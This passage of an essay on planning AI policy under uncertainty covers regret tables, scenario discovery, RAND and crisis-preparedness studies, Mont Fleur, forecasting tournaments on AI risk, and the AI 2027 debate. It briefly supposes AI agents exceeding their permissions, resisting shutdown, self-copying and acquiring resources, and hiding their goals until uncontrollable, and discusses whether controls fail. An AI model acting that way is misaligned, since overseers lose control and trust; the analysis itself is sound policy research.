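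Forecasts are harder to interpret when a scenario depends on what people choose. Nearly all the experts interviewed for the Tool AI pathway preferred that kind of future, at least in the near term. If forecasters still gave its milestones a low chance, they might think that tool-like systems can't deliver the benefits, or that companies will build autonomous agents anyway. A government could address the second problem, but to estimate how much a particular policy would help, it would need two forecasts of the same milestone, one with the policy and one without.

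## Choosing plans that hold up across many futures

A planner can start by finding the conditions under which a plan fails, and only later consider how likely those conditions are. Researchers at RAND have worked this way since the early 1990s and call it robust decision making. According to Lempert and Popper, the two of them were working separately on problems such as climate change and eastern Europe's move from communism to markets, while their colleague Steve Bankes was trying to work out how an imperfect computer model could still help people prepare for the next war.

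*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) argues that any small set of stories about the distant future is bound to be wrong, and that a plan built around the best guess may fail when something unexpected happens. But a computer can calculate how a plan does in thousands of futures. If those futures are varied enough, one of them should be close enough to what happens to be useful. *Reinvigorating the Scenario Technique to Expand Uncertainty Consideration* (Trutnevyte, Guivarch and colleagues, 2016) similarly argues that most climate and energy studies with a handful of scenarios capture only part of the uncertainty.

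Lempert and colleagues look for a robust plan, one that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives in a wide range of futures, even when people with different values judge the results. Such a plan may not be the best in any single future.

### How the loop works

Analysts begin by listing four things: the actions a planner could take, the uncertainties outside the planner's control, the relationships that determine how both affect outcomes, and the measures for judging those outcomes. For the benefits office in the matrix exercise, one action is keeping a certain number of caseworkers. The uncertainties include how fast AI agents improve and how often they exceed their permissions. One measure is the share of claims the office pays correctly. Analysts then build the relationships into a computer model that can calculate the result of any plan in any future.

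Someone then proposes a plan, and the computer runs it in many futures to find those where it does badly. People examine the failures. If a failure depends on something impossible, they remove that future. Otherwise they change the plan and run it again. Lempert and colleagues leave the search to the computer because people are good at inventing plans but often ignore evidence against them. The researchers would rather include a few impossible futures than leave out one that matters, since people can remove the impossible ones later.

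### Regret

Every plan has poor results in a terrible future, so a low payoff alone doesn't show that the plan was a bad choice. Regret is a fairer measure. It is how much worse a plan does in a given future than the best available plan for that future:

regret = payoff of the best plan in that future − payoff of this plan in that future

The table gives invented payoffs for three AI policies, with the regret in brackets.

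| Plan | Slow progress | Continued progress | Take-off | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 8 (0) | 5 (1) | 0 (8) | 8 |
| Prepare moderately | 6 (2) | 6 (0) | 5 (3) | 3 |
| Restrict early | 2 (6) | 4 (2) | 8 (0) | 6 |

One rule, which Lempert and colleagues take from L. J. Savage, is to choose the plan whose largest regret is smallest. Here that plan is moderate preparation. People who disagree about the odds can still agree on this choice if they accept the payoffs, because the calculation doesn't use the odds.

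Analysts sometimes divide a plan's regret in each future by the best payoff possible in that future, because falling $100 short matters more if the best plan would have earned $200 than if it would have earned $1 million.

### Scenarios as regions of failure

Thousands of regrets are too many to take in from a table. *Thinking Inside the Box* (Bryant and Lempert, 2010) describes a way to summarise them, called scenario discovery. *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) explains that a scenario in this sense is a set of futures in which a proposed policy fails to meet its goals. Analysts therefore start with a plan, and a different plan would produce different scenarios.

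An algorithm called the patient rule induction method (PRIM) finds these sets. It starts with a box that contains every future and has one dimension for each uncertainty. It tries slicing a little off each side, makes the cut that leaves failures as the highest share of the futures still inside, and repeats. The final box can be described by a short list of conditions. For the plan to disband the human teams, the conditions might be that agents exceed their permissions more than once in 1,000 tasks and that training a new caseworker takes over six months.

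Analysts judge a box by its coverage, which is the share of all failures that fall inside it, and its density, which is the share of futures inside it where the plan fails. Suppose the plan fails in 100 of 1,000 futures, and the box contains 80 futures, including 60 of the failures. Its coverage is 60% and its density is 75%. Cutting the box down further usually raises density but lowers coverage, so someone has to decide which matters more. Low coverage leaves many failures unexplained, and low density produces many false alarms.

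EMA Workbench's software tutorial *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, modelled on Bryant and Lempert's work, starts with 882 futures, of which 89 are cases of interest. The first box contains 45 futures, all of them cases of interest, so its density is 100%, but its coverage is only 51%. The box also takes six conditions to define, which is a lot to fit into a story that a minister will remember.

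Some of the conditions may also result from chance in the sample. *A generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery* (2018), a presentation on improving the algorithm, warns that PRIM tends to overfit, treating chance patterns as real. One remedy is to test each condition statistically and discard any box with a condition that could easily have arisen by chance.

### A target with a safety valve

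Lempert and colleagues demonstrated robust decision making by asking how to combine economic growth with a healthy environment over the twenty-first century. They used a simple model of the world with a rich North and a poor South. One plan, No Increase, aimed to halt growth in pollution by 2010 and at first looked robust.

A computer search from 500 random starting points then found the worst future for No Increase. In that future, economies grow very fast, and reducing pollution in the South costs about ten times as much as it did in the past. Governments keep to the target anyway, and the South's economy collapses. On one of the study's measures of human welfare, No Increase scored −7% and the best alternative scored 6%, a regret of 13 percentage points.

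So the researchers added a limit on costs. Under the new plan, Safety Valve, governments pursue the same target but relax it whenever the annual cost exceeds 1% of national income. The researchers tested this plan in 2,278 futures, and its regret exceeded two percentage points in only 51. In the worst of these, pollution grows unchecked and causes waves of deadly epidemics.

Only then did they turn to probabilities. They found the plan that did best on average in those 51 futures, a looser target that governments enforce whatever it costs. They calculated that a planner should switch to it only if each of the 51 futures is nearly ten times as likely as each of the other 2,227. At ten to one, the combined chance of the 51 futures is

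(51 × 10) ÷ (51 × 10 + 2,227) = 19%.

This is a break-even probability like the one in the previous section, except that the researchers improved the plan before calculating it. The calculation treats all futures within each group as equally likely, but nobody knows whether they are.

The researchers also asked RAND experts for surprises that might make the plan fail. The experts suggested a technological breakthrough that makes economies much cleaner, a global epidemic, and later generations who live in virtual worlds and no longer care about nature. When the researchers added the breakthrough, Safety Valve failed in 61 of 2,264 futures, and the odds needed to abandon it fell to about five to one, or a combined chance of 12%.

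Lempert and colleagues concluded that these surprises did not seriously threaten the plan, but acknowledged that the experts could have found ones that did if they had had more time or a model that allowed larger changes. The model left out education, for example, so schools could not play a part in any plan or future. They offered the study as a demonstration of the method and made no policy recommendations. Later users have had more practical aims. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* describes how seven American states used the method to look for ways to make the Colorado River basin less vulnerable.

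### A future missing from the table

A missing future can also change the choice in the small table of AI policies. Suppose moderate preparation includes a government hub where inspectors can test every company's most advanced model, and the planners never considered that attackers might break in and steal all the models at once. In that future, waiting has a payoff of 4 because there is no hub, moderate preparation has a payoff of −6, and early restriction has a payoff of 5 because there are fewer powerful models to steal. The regrets are 1 for waiting, 11 for moderate preparation and 0 for early restriction.

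| Plan | Largest regret in the three listed futures | Largest regret with the theft added |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 8 | 8 |
| Prepare moderately | 3 | 11 |
| Restrict early | 6 | 6 |

Early restriction is now the best choice under the rule, although the first three futures have not changed. A fifth future could change the choice again. The rule protects only against futures in the table, and a planner who has left out the theft gets no warning that the choice depends on it.

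The rule also ignores how likely the theft is, so even a one-in-a-million chance would change the choice. A planner who considers the first three futures equally likely and wants the highest average payoff would be less easily moved. In those three futures, moderate preparation beats early restriction by an average of 1 point, and in the theft it loses by 11. If q is the probability of the theft, restriction becomes the better choice when

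11 × q > 1 × (1 − q), or q > 1/12, about 8%.

Lempert and colleagues recognise this fault in Savage's rule and add that group members can manipulate it by misstating how seriously they take each future. They therefore look for plans with low regret in most futures, rather than letting the rule decide, and then tell decision-makers where the chosen plan fails. This deals with unlikely futures but not with futures that nobody included, and they say their method is most vulnerable when the futures are not diverse enough.

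### Plans that can change

One way to prepare for futures missing from the table is to prefer steps that people can undo. Suppose the government builds a smaller hub that officials can disconnect within hours. It is less useful, so the payoffs in the three listed futures fall to 5, 5 and 4, but the payoff in the theft rises from −6 to 2. Its largest regret across all four futures is 4, lower than for any other plan. Planners who looked only at the three listed futures would have rejected the smaller hub, because its largest regret there is also 4 and the original plan's is 3. The case for reversible steps therefore depends on expecting the table to be incomplete.

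Some steps can't be reversed. For example, nobody can recall an AI model that thousands of people have already downloaded. A government can repeal a restriction on releasing models, but the companies it held back may not recover. Being able to reverse a step helps only if someone notices the problem in time.

Reserves are useful for a similar reason. Spare money, trained staff and backup systems can help in a crisis whose cause nobody predicted, and Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience relies partly on this. The benefits office's core of trained staff would help whether the agents fail because of a cyberattack, a lawsuit or a bankrupt supplier. But reserves cost a lot of money even when nothing is going wrong, so they are an obvious target for budget cuts.

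A planner can also decide in advance when to change course. Lempert and colleagues recommend James Dewar's Assumption-Based Planning as a framework. It combines hedges against bad futures, actions that influence which future happens, and signposts that show when the mix needs to change. A signpost becomes a trigger when people agree beforehand what level will prompt a response. Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005) recommend in *Shaping the Future* that policies include such mechanisms, and Safety Valve's 1% limit is an example.

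Adaptive pathways link several triggers into a map of possible routes. A town that floods might install local pumps, knowing they will be enough only until the water rises by a certain amount. Beyond that tipping point, it will need regional pumps or have to move buildings. Planners work out these routes at the start so that an early step doesn't block a later one, for example by allowing new houses on land the town may have to give up. According to Uncertain Futures' *Scenario discovery*, analysts can use scenario discovery to locate the tipping points.

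Reversible steps and reserves help more with futures nobody has imagined than triggers and pathways do, because people can't watch for something they haven't thought of. A trigger that isn't tied to a particular cause partly solves this problem. For example, the benefits office could agree to review its whole plan if any measure it tracks moves outside the range it had imagined, even if nobody can explain why.

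### Triggers for AI policy

Sarma and colleagues apply much of this thinking to AI in their 2026 review of AGI forecasting for RAND. They want governments to use forecasts to structure scenarios rather than as dates to plan around. A forecast that gives AGI a real chance of arriving by 2030 is then a reason to have a plan for 2030, even if the forecaster's median estimate is much later.

The review separates policies that are useful on any timeline from those that are useful only on some. The first group includes technical expertise in government, the ability to test AI systems, and forums for international coordination. The second includes strict near-term safety requirements, which make sense only if powerful AI is coming soon, and waiting to see what happens to jobs, which makes sense only if it is not. Governments should revisit the second group when the evidence changes. The review's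 two examples of such a change are AI completing several-week software projects without human help and AI substantially automating more than 50% of AI research.

Different policies also need different evidence. Security measures should respond to what AI can do in tests, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it. Help for workers can respond to actual job losses, but a government may need years to pass laws and set up retraining programmes, so it has to start preparing long before job losses trigger that help. Sarma and colleagues would fund research, infrastructure and training continuously, regardless of forecasts.

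The second trigger would be hard to use as written. It would fail the clairvoyance test because "substantially" is undefined, and the companies that know the figure may not want to share it. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that possibility and suggest industry-wide agreements on how to measure the figure.

The review also seems inconsistent, because it recommends clear, concrete triggers but a later chapter warns against "trip wires" that set off an automatic response. AI has already passed professional exams and reached top scores on tests that were expected to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. The two positions are compatible if a trigger only obliges officials to reassess their plan, but they could do that and then take no action. It would be safer to pair each trigger with a default action that goes ahead unless someone stops it.

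Language models drafted most of the review's text from the researchers' outlines. Human reviewers found wrong dates, misattributed quotations, citations of papers that did not exist, and claims that sounded more certain than their sources. The researchers say they checked every reference and saw no sign that the errors favoured one conclusion. The review is therefore a reasonable guide to the literature. However, its triggers are the researchers' own suggestions, and it offers no evidence that governments with such triggers respond better.

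### What a government must be able to do

Capability-based planning starts from what a government must be able to do in a crisis, whatever causes it. Defence and emergency planners already use it, and Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) apply it to AI in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. They point out that an influenza pandemic topped Britain's official list of risks from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not account for a disease that people without symptoms could spread.

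The paper sorts its scenarios into four threat classes: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks, and cyberattacks. Within each class, it combines three yes-or-no factors, such as whether somebody intends the harm and whether a person approves the crucial action. This is meant to prevent the kind of bias the paper attributes to an older American set, in which 12 of 15 scenarios involved terrorism. Three yes-or-no factors give eight combinations per class, or 32 scenarios in all, but the matrix has 28 and one of the paper's charts shows 29.

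The other side of the matrix lists 65 capabilities, each pairing an action with a target, such as containing AI systems that are already in use. For each capability in each scenario, raters answer three yes-or-no questions:

- Does the scenario create a need for the capability?
- Could a competent government improvise it in time?
- Would the response fail without it?

They then score its effectiveness and its harmful side effects from 1 to 3. A government can apply different decision rules to the same ratings. The paper tries five, including one that counts only capabilities that change the course of the crisis and one that counts only those with no substitute.

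So far, this is a pilot in which the researchers did the rating themselves and covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each rated at most twice. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that if this holds up, a government could start work before agreeing on its strategy. The agreement between the rules is weaker evidence than it appears, because four of the five count capabilities as qualifying even if they are only partly effective. Under the rule that requires a decisive effect, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, while containing AI systems in use ranked first with 32%.

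Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, so a government with most of them might still fail. The researchers also estimated how often a government would need a capability it could not improvise. This preparation gap was 62% for loss of control, 57% for concentration of power, 38% for biological attacks and 36% for cyberattacks. The order is plausible, since health and cybersecurity agencies already exist and no agency has ever had to shut down an AI system that resisted. That lack of experience also makes the loss-of-control ratings the closest to guesswork.

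Mengesha and colleagues deliberately leave out triggers, so their method shows what a government should have but not when to pay for it. They also give every scenario equal weight, so the ranking depends on how many scenarios of each kind the library contains. They acknowledge that their choice of threat classes and factors limits what anyone can find. In the pilot, for example, four of the 13 capabilities involve containing computing power, models, deployed systems or infrastructure. None of these qualified in any biological scenario, so a government that had imagined only biological attacks would have had no reason to build them.

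## Whether a shared set of scenarios helps optimists and pessimists

A robust plan lets people act together even when they disagree about the odds. Many advocates of shared scenarios also hope that a common set will get opponents talking, show them where they differ, or bring their views closer together. Each of these claims needs its own evidence. Opponents can build scenarios together and then use simple arithmetic to locate much of their disagreement, but there is hardly any evidence that this makes them agree.

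### Mont Fleur

The best-known case of opponents writing scenarios together comes from South Africa in the last years of apartheid. In mid-1991, Pieter le Roux, an economist at the University of the Western Cape, was asked to organise another conference on the country's economic future, and decided to try something else. He worked with the political scientist Vincent Maphai and consulted members of two liberation movements, the African National Congress (ANC) and the Pan Africanist Congress. The team had 22 members, including public officials, academics, trade unionists and business people, according to a Spanish edition of the project's report on the Reos Partners website. Adam Kahane, a scenario planner from Shell in London, facilitated.

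The team held three workshops of three days each at the Mont Fleur conference centre outside Cape Town. According to DNA India's *Flight of the Flamingos*, members began with thirty stories, combined them into nine, and had four by the end of the second workshop. As Deeper News' *The Mont Fleur Scenarios* records, a South African newspaper printed the four in July 1992. Each describes the decade to 2002:

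- In Ostrich, the white government avoids a negotiated settlement and the country remains without a representative government.
- In Lame Duck, the two sides settle, but a weak government tries to please everyone during a long transition and satisfies nobody.
- In Icarus, a popular black government takes power quickly, faces few constitutional limits, and spends until the economy crashes.
- In Flight of the Flamingos, the transition succeeds and everyone in the society rises slowly and together.

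The project's own report documents the team, the meetings and the four stories, and says the participants agreed that all four were plausible and relevant, which is an achievement for people from such different camps. Claims about what happened between the participants have weaker support. The Mail & Guardian writes that some of the groups were publicly hostile to each other and that careful facilitation got them working together. DNA India reports that former adversaries listened to each other for the first time. Such details can only come from people who were there, and Kahane, who has done much to spread the story, later wrote books about the method and advised others on using it.

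Mont Fleur is good evidence that opponents can agree on a list of futures, but it is harder to show that the scenarios changed what anyone did. South Africa did reach a settlement and hold democratic elections in 1994, much as in Flight of the Flamingos. However, formal negotiations had begun before the newspaper printed the scenarios, and nobody can know how the negotiations would have gone without them.

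### Swapping the weights

Once an optimist and a pessimist about AI share a list of scenarios, each can give two kinds of number: how likely each scenario is, and how likely a catastrophe would be if that scenario happened. The total risk is the sum, over all the scenarios, of one multiplied by the other:

total risk = sum of (chance of the scenario × risk within it)

The table gives invented figures for two people who use the same three scenarios.

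| AI progress | Optimist's chance | Optimist's risk within it | Pessimist's chance | Pessimist's risk within it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 50% | 0.1% | 20% | 1% |
| Moderate | 40% | 0.5% | 40% | 10% |
| Rapid | 10% | 5% | 40% | 40% |

The optimist's total is 0.05 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.75%, and the pessimist's is 0.2 + 4 + 16 = 20.2%. An observer who saw only the totals might guess that the pessimist is more worried because he expects AI to advance faster.

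Most of the gap between their totals comes from the risks they assign to the scenarios, rather than from their views on how fast progress will be. If the optimist came to share the pessimist's view of how likely each scenario is but kept her own risks, her total would rise from 0.75% to only 2.2%, about a ninth of his. If she instead kept her view of the speed and adopted his risks, her total would rise to 8.5%.

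The two differences also reinforce each other. The full gap is about 19.5 percentage points. Changing only the optimist's chances to match the pessimist's adds 1.5 points to her total, and changing only her risks adds 7.8. The remaining 10 points or so appear only if she changes both, because speed matters much more to someone who already thinks that rapid progress is dangerous.

The pessimist gets 16 of his 20.2 points from the rapid scenario. If he accepted the optimist's 5% in that scenario and changed nothing else, his total would fall to 6.2%. The two would therefore learn more from discussing why one says 5% and the other 40% than from comparing forecasts of the next few years. They also can't count on events to settle their disagreement. If progress is slow, the gap between them shrinks to less than one point, but if it is rapid, the gap widens to 35 points.

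Real answers to such questions are less reliable than they look in a table. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed to a survey in which the public's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the question used odds instead of percentages. An employee of the Institute replied that the team was surprised by the size of the effect, but that experts and superforecasters were probably less susceptible to it.

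The table also doesn't record people's values. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, divides disagreements about AI risk into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Clearly defined scenarios can remove some of the definitional disagreements, and the chances and risks in the table record factual and causal ones. But two people who both put a risk at 5% may still disagree about whether that is acceptable.

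### Four months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether arguing about risks brings people's forecasts closer together. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, a mix of superforecasters and experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They forecast these risks, explained their reasons to each other in teams, and could earn bonuses for writing persuasive arguments and for correctly predicting other participants' forecasts.

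AI divided the experts and superforecasters more than any other risk. The median AI expert saw a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster saw a 0.38% chance, according to *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), a report on a follow-up study. Few people changed their minds, and *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months.

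The format may have been partly to blame. In the comments on the announcement, one participant recalled that feedback often took more than a week and that the team consisted of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

Karger and colleagues suggest that participants' views may have moved so little because they were looking for support for what they already believed rather than carefully weighing evidence, on questions where they wouldn't soon be embarrassed by a wrong answer. As evidence, they point out that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried others were. The overestimate does suggest bias. The extreme long-range forecasts can be explained without it, because someone who thinks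 the danger starts when AI surpasses people would expect fairly ordinary years before that and terrible ones afterwards.

A better track record might give one side a reason to defer to the other. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Experts expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2035, but AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, experts gave an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, and superforecasters gave 9.7%.

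This is some reason to trust the experts more on the speed of AI, although four measures are not many. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Accuracy on the short-term questions was also almost uncorrelated with beliefs about long-term risk. If the disagreement resembles the invented table, being right about speed would settle only the smaller part of it.

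### Eight weeks with 22 people

In April and May 2023, the Institute tried again with fewer people and much more contact between them. It recruited 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1%. It also recruited 11 "concerned" participants, whom it expected to give more than 10% for "existential catastrophe". This slightly broader category included extinction and any collapse that left humanity tiny or very poor for at least a million years. The project used adversarial collaboration, in which opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds.

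The participants read background material, debated online, and had a one-to-one call with someone from the other side every two weeks. On each call they summarised the other person's view and looked for "cruxes", meaning questions whose answers would change their forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Median chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
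|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Even the drop from 25% to 20% was not mainly due to the sceptics. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three cited the public and political response to AI after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap either, since Rosenberg and colleagues found that each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Sarma and colleagues similarly observe that people with the same training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data can reach very different conclusions about AI.

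The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes that would resolve by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%. This average weights each possible answer by how likely it is, so it can be small even when one answer would change a forecast a lot. In an illustration from the report, a person whose forecast is 25% thinks there is a one in five chance of an event that would lower it to 6%, and she would raise it to 30% if the event didn't happen. That question still counts as only modestly informative, because the event probably won't happen.

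The two sides also wanted to know different things. The concerned group's best questions were about alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. The sceptics doubted theoretical arguments, but would change their minds if AI systems showed harmful power-seeking behaviour in the real world or if new lethal technologies appeared. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities were weak cruxes. This is a problem for scenario writers, because many AI scenario sets vary pace, adoption and jobs. To locate this disagreement, a set would need to vary how often AI systems develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society responds.

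Both groups in the study thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100. The median probability was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned, and swapping these weights would barely change either group's forecast of catastrophe. The groups disagree about what happens after such AI arrives, and how soon it happens. The median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the sceptics.

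A question that stops at 2100 leaves out most of what someone with the later date might worry about. For the next thousand years and a wider range of bad outcomes, including a halving of the population and very low well-being, the study's median estimates were 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned. For the death of more than 60% of humanity by 2100, the medians were still 1% and 32%, so the longer period probably accounts for most of the narrowing. Scenario sets that end in 2030 therefore can't show one of the few points on which these groups nearly agree.

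One sceptic thought the gap should make no difference to policy, because a 1% chance and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying are both "too damn high". That is right under the break-even test for precautions with minor downsides, but not necessarily for something with downsides as large as those of delaying AI by decades.

The sample was small, and the organisers chose people because they disagreed strongly. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended some of the concerned participants. Still, agreement would be an unusual result for such an exercise. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations and found that about 34% reported a change of belief, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. Scholars can often test their theories with a joint experiment, but participants can't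 do that for a catastrophe in 2100.

### What the authors of *AI 2027* and their critics agree on

In November 2025, three of the people who wrote *AI 2027* published a joint statement with Narayanan and Kapoor, who had argued that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will spread gradually, like those of electricity. The statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), grew partly out of a two-day workshop in July, where members of both camps looked for strongly held disagreements about the next few years. The statement reports that its writers were surprised to find none. This fits the Institute's result, since people who expect much the same until 2029 will struggle to find a question that could show before then which of them is right.

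The statement lists eleven points of agreement. Several concern what to do now:

- Nobody has solved alignment, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned.
- AI systems should not have autonomous control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres.
- Developers should disclose their safety measures and accept independent audits, and whistleblowers need better protection.
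- Governments need enough expertise to follow the technology, and should watch for any company that is secretly using AI to improve AI very quickly.

Other points of agreement are predictions. Both sides thought AI would probably turn out at least as important as the internet. They also thought "strong AGI", which can match or beat the best people at virtually everything people do, would probably not arrive before 2029. The margin was narrow on the *AI 2027* side, where the median estimates were 2030, 2033 and 2035.

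Some of the agreement comes from the definitions. Both sides accept that AI is a normal technology before strong AGI, and that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal, but it would be hard to call a machine that can do nearly everyone's job normal. The two points are still useful because they show that these two camps disagree a great deal about whether a scenario will happen. The Institute's two groups, by contrast, agreed that very capable AI would come but disagreed about the consequences. Since "optimists" and "pessimists" about AI do not all disagree about the same thing, each pair needs to work out how much of its own disagreement is about whether a scenario will happen and how much is about its consequences.

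Opponents can also agree and still be wrong, as both groups in the tournament were when they underestimated AI. The joint statement says that before strong AGI, AI will not be able to work on its own for long periods. Three months later, METR's 50% time horizon for software tasks was 12 hours, so whether that claim holds now depends on what counts as long.

The main remaining disagreement is about what happens when AI automates AI research. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* team calls the difference "paradigmatic". The team expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and to become capable enough to overcome the obstacles the team's critics list. Narayanan and Kapoor think the obstacles lie outside the technology, in the need for real-world feedback and in how slowly organisations change, so AI cannot remove them by improving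 its own design. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years.

### The case for resilience

Because people predict social effects badly, Narayanan and Kapoor would rather governments became good at noticing harm and adapting quickly, whatever the cause, than prepared for a list of predicted harms. They note in a guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that AI companions and the harm done by flattering chatbots took most observers by surprise, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections had not happened. A government that relies on a list will therefore prepare for some harms that never come and miss others that do.

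They also argue that benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, not when a laboratory develops it. There are many steps between the two, such as turning a model into a product, teaching people to use it and changing the law, and people can intervene at each one. Governments can therefore worry less about how fast capabilities improve.

This is persuasive for harms that appear early and that people can repair, but much less so for an AI system that hides its goals until nobody can stop it, or one that causes harm inside a laboratory before it is deployed. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people can keep AI under control without solving alignment, and that this does not seem particularly hard. *AI 2027* agrees for weaker systems but expects such controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. Resilience is still good common ground, because the government expertise and outside audits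 it requires are on the list that both sides signed.

### Who picks the scenarios

*AI 2027* has pressed Narayanan and Kapoor to describe 2035, 2045 or whatever year they think AI will have transformed the world. They decline, saying this kind of scenario forecasting is "only a meaningful activity within their worldview". They think institutions and political choices could lead to radically different futures, so a dated story gives a false sense of what can be known. Asking everyone to work from the same dated scenarios would therefore already favour one side.

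The choice of scenarios can also favour one side in less obvious ways. O'Reilly presents nearly every debate about AI as an argument over whether it will be an economic singularity or a normal technology, then concedes that this may not be the most useful framing. The British set has no scenario with very fast progress under human control, so an optimist who expects that outcome cannot assign it a probability.

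Mont Fleur had the same problem. Foresight for Development's *Scenarios of change in South Africa* says that large companies had sponsored other sets of scenarios for the country. According to an extract on AbeBooks from Kahane's book, le Roux and Maphai first planned to answer with a set from the opposition. They assembled a mixed team instead, which made the result harder to dismiss as propaganda but did not make it neutral. Reos Partners describes the four stories as three dark prophecies and "one bright vision of a future to work towards". Someone who wanted the new government to spend heavily would have found that policy mainly in the Icarus story, where it wrecks the economy.

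The choice of scenarios can even change where a disagreement seems to lie. Suppose the optimist and pessimist from the table replace their three speeds with two scenarios, one in which people keep control of AI and one in which they lose it. Both think losing control would bring a 50% risk of catastrophe and keeping it would bring none. The optimist puts the chance of losing control at 1.5% and the pessimist puts it at 40.4%, so their totals are still 0.75% and 20.2%. The whole gap now comes from how likely they think each scenario is, not from the risks within the scenarios. Both descriptions are correct, and together they show that the disagreement is mainly about control rather than speed.

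A fair procedure would let each side propose scenarios and draw its own boundaries, then have both sides fill in both tables. The Mont Fleur team did something like the first step when it began with thirty stories of its own. If the two sides disagree widely in one table but not in the other, they have found which question to discuss. Both will still miss any future that neither thought to propose.

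## How often outcomes fall outside the expected range

Two people can propose scenarios fairly, fill in every table and still both be surprised by what happens. Researchers can partly measure how often this occurs, and have spent decades comparing the ranges people write down with the actual results. In most fields the ranges are too narrow. The record on AI is shorter and contains large errors in both directions.

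### What counts as a miss

A forecast interval is easy to check. If someone is 90% sure that an AI system will score between 40% and 60% on a test, a score of 70% is a miss. A single miss proves little, because a forecaster whose 90% intervals are the right width will still miss one time in ten. Over twenty such intervals on unrelated questions, that forecaster should expect about two misses and has only a 4% chance of five or more.

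A median conveys much less about a forecaster's expectations than an interval does. It means only that she thinks the outcome is as likely to fall above it as below, so even a large miss does not show that the outcome surprised her. If experts' median date for an event is 2030 and it happens in 2025, they may still have thought 2025 quite possible.

A scenario set misses when the outcome falls outside the range its scenarios cover. This is much harder to score, because most sets have no stated boundaries or probability of containing the outcome. The Government Office for Science expects the real future to include elements of each of its five scenarios, but almost any future would fit that description. One way to test a set is to treat the two ends of each axis as an interval. The Office calls these ends the bounds of what is plausible for 2030, but not absolute limits.

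Small gaps then add up quickly. Suppose each of the six British axes has a 90% chance of covering the truth, and the axes are independent. The chance that all six do is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 53%.

If the axes were independent, the team would need about 98% coverage on each to be 90% sure of covering all six. In practice the axes are linked. With 90% coverage on each, the chance of covering all six could range from 40%, if the misses never coincided, to 90%, if they always did. The calculation also leaves out factors that have no axis.

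### Intervals in other fields

In the classic test of interval estimates, published in 1982 as *A Progress Report on the Training of Probability Assessors*, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked people, mostly Harvard business students, to estimate quantities such as American egg production. For each quantity, participants gave a range that they were 98% sure contained the answer. About 20 of every 1,000 answers should have fallen outside these ranges, but 426 did in one set of 1,000.

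Physicists measuring constants have more reason to be careful than students guessing about eggs. Even so, when Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff compared old measurements with later, much better ones in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986), they found that scientists had often stated errors that were too small. In 1941, for example, Raymond Birge recommended a value for the speed of light of 299,776 kilometres per second, give or take 4. The accepted value is now about 299,792, so he was off by four times his stated uncertainty. Physicists can estimate the random scatter in their readings fairly well, but an error that affects every reading in the same way is much harder to allow for, because nobody has noticed it.

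Energy forecasts have the same weakness. Alexander Shlyakhter, Daniel Kammen and colleagues compared official American projections with what happened, in *Quantifying the Credibility of Energy Projections from Trends in Past Data* (1994). They measured each error against the spread the forecasters had given. Very large errors were far more common than a bell curve allows, and a curve that falls away more slowly fitted better. A bell curve puts about 0.3% of cases more than three standard deviations from the centre, while a simple exponential curve can put 5% there, more than 15 times as many.

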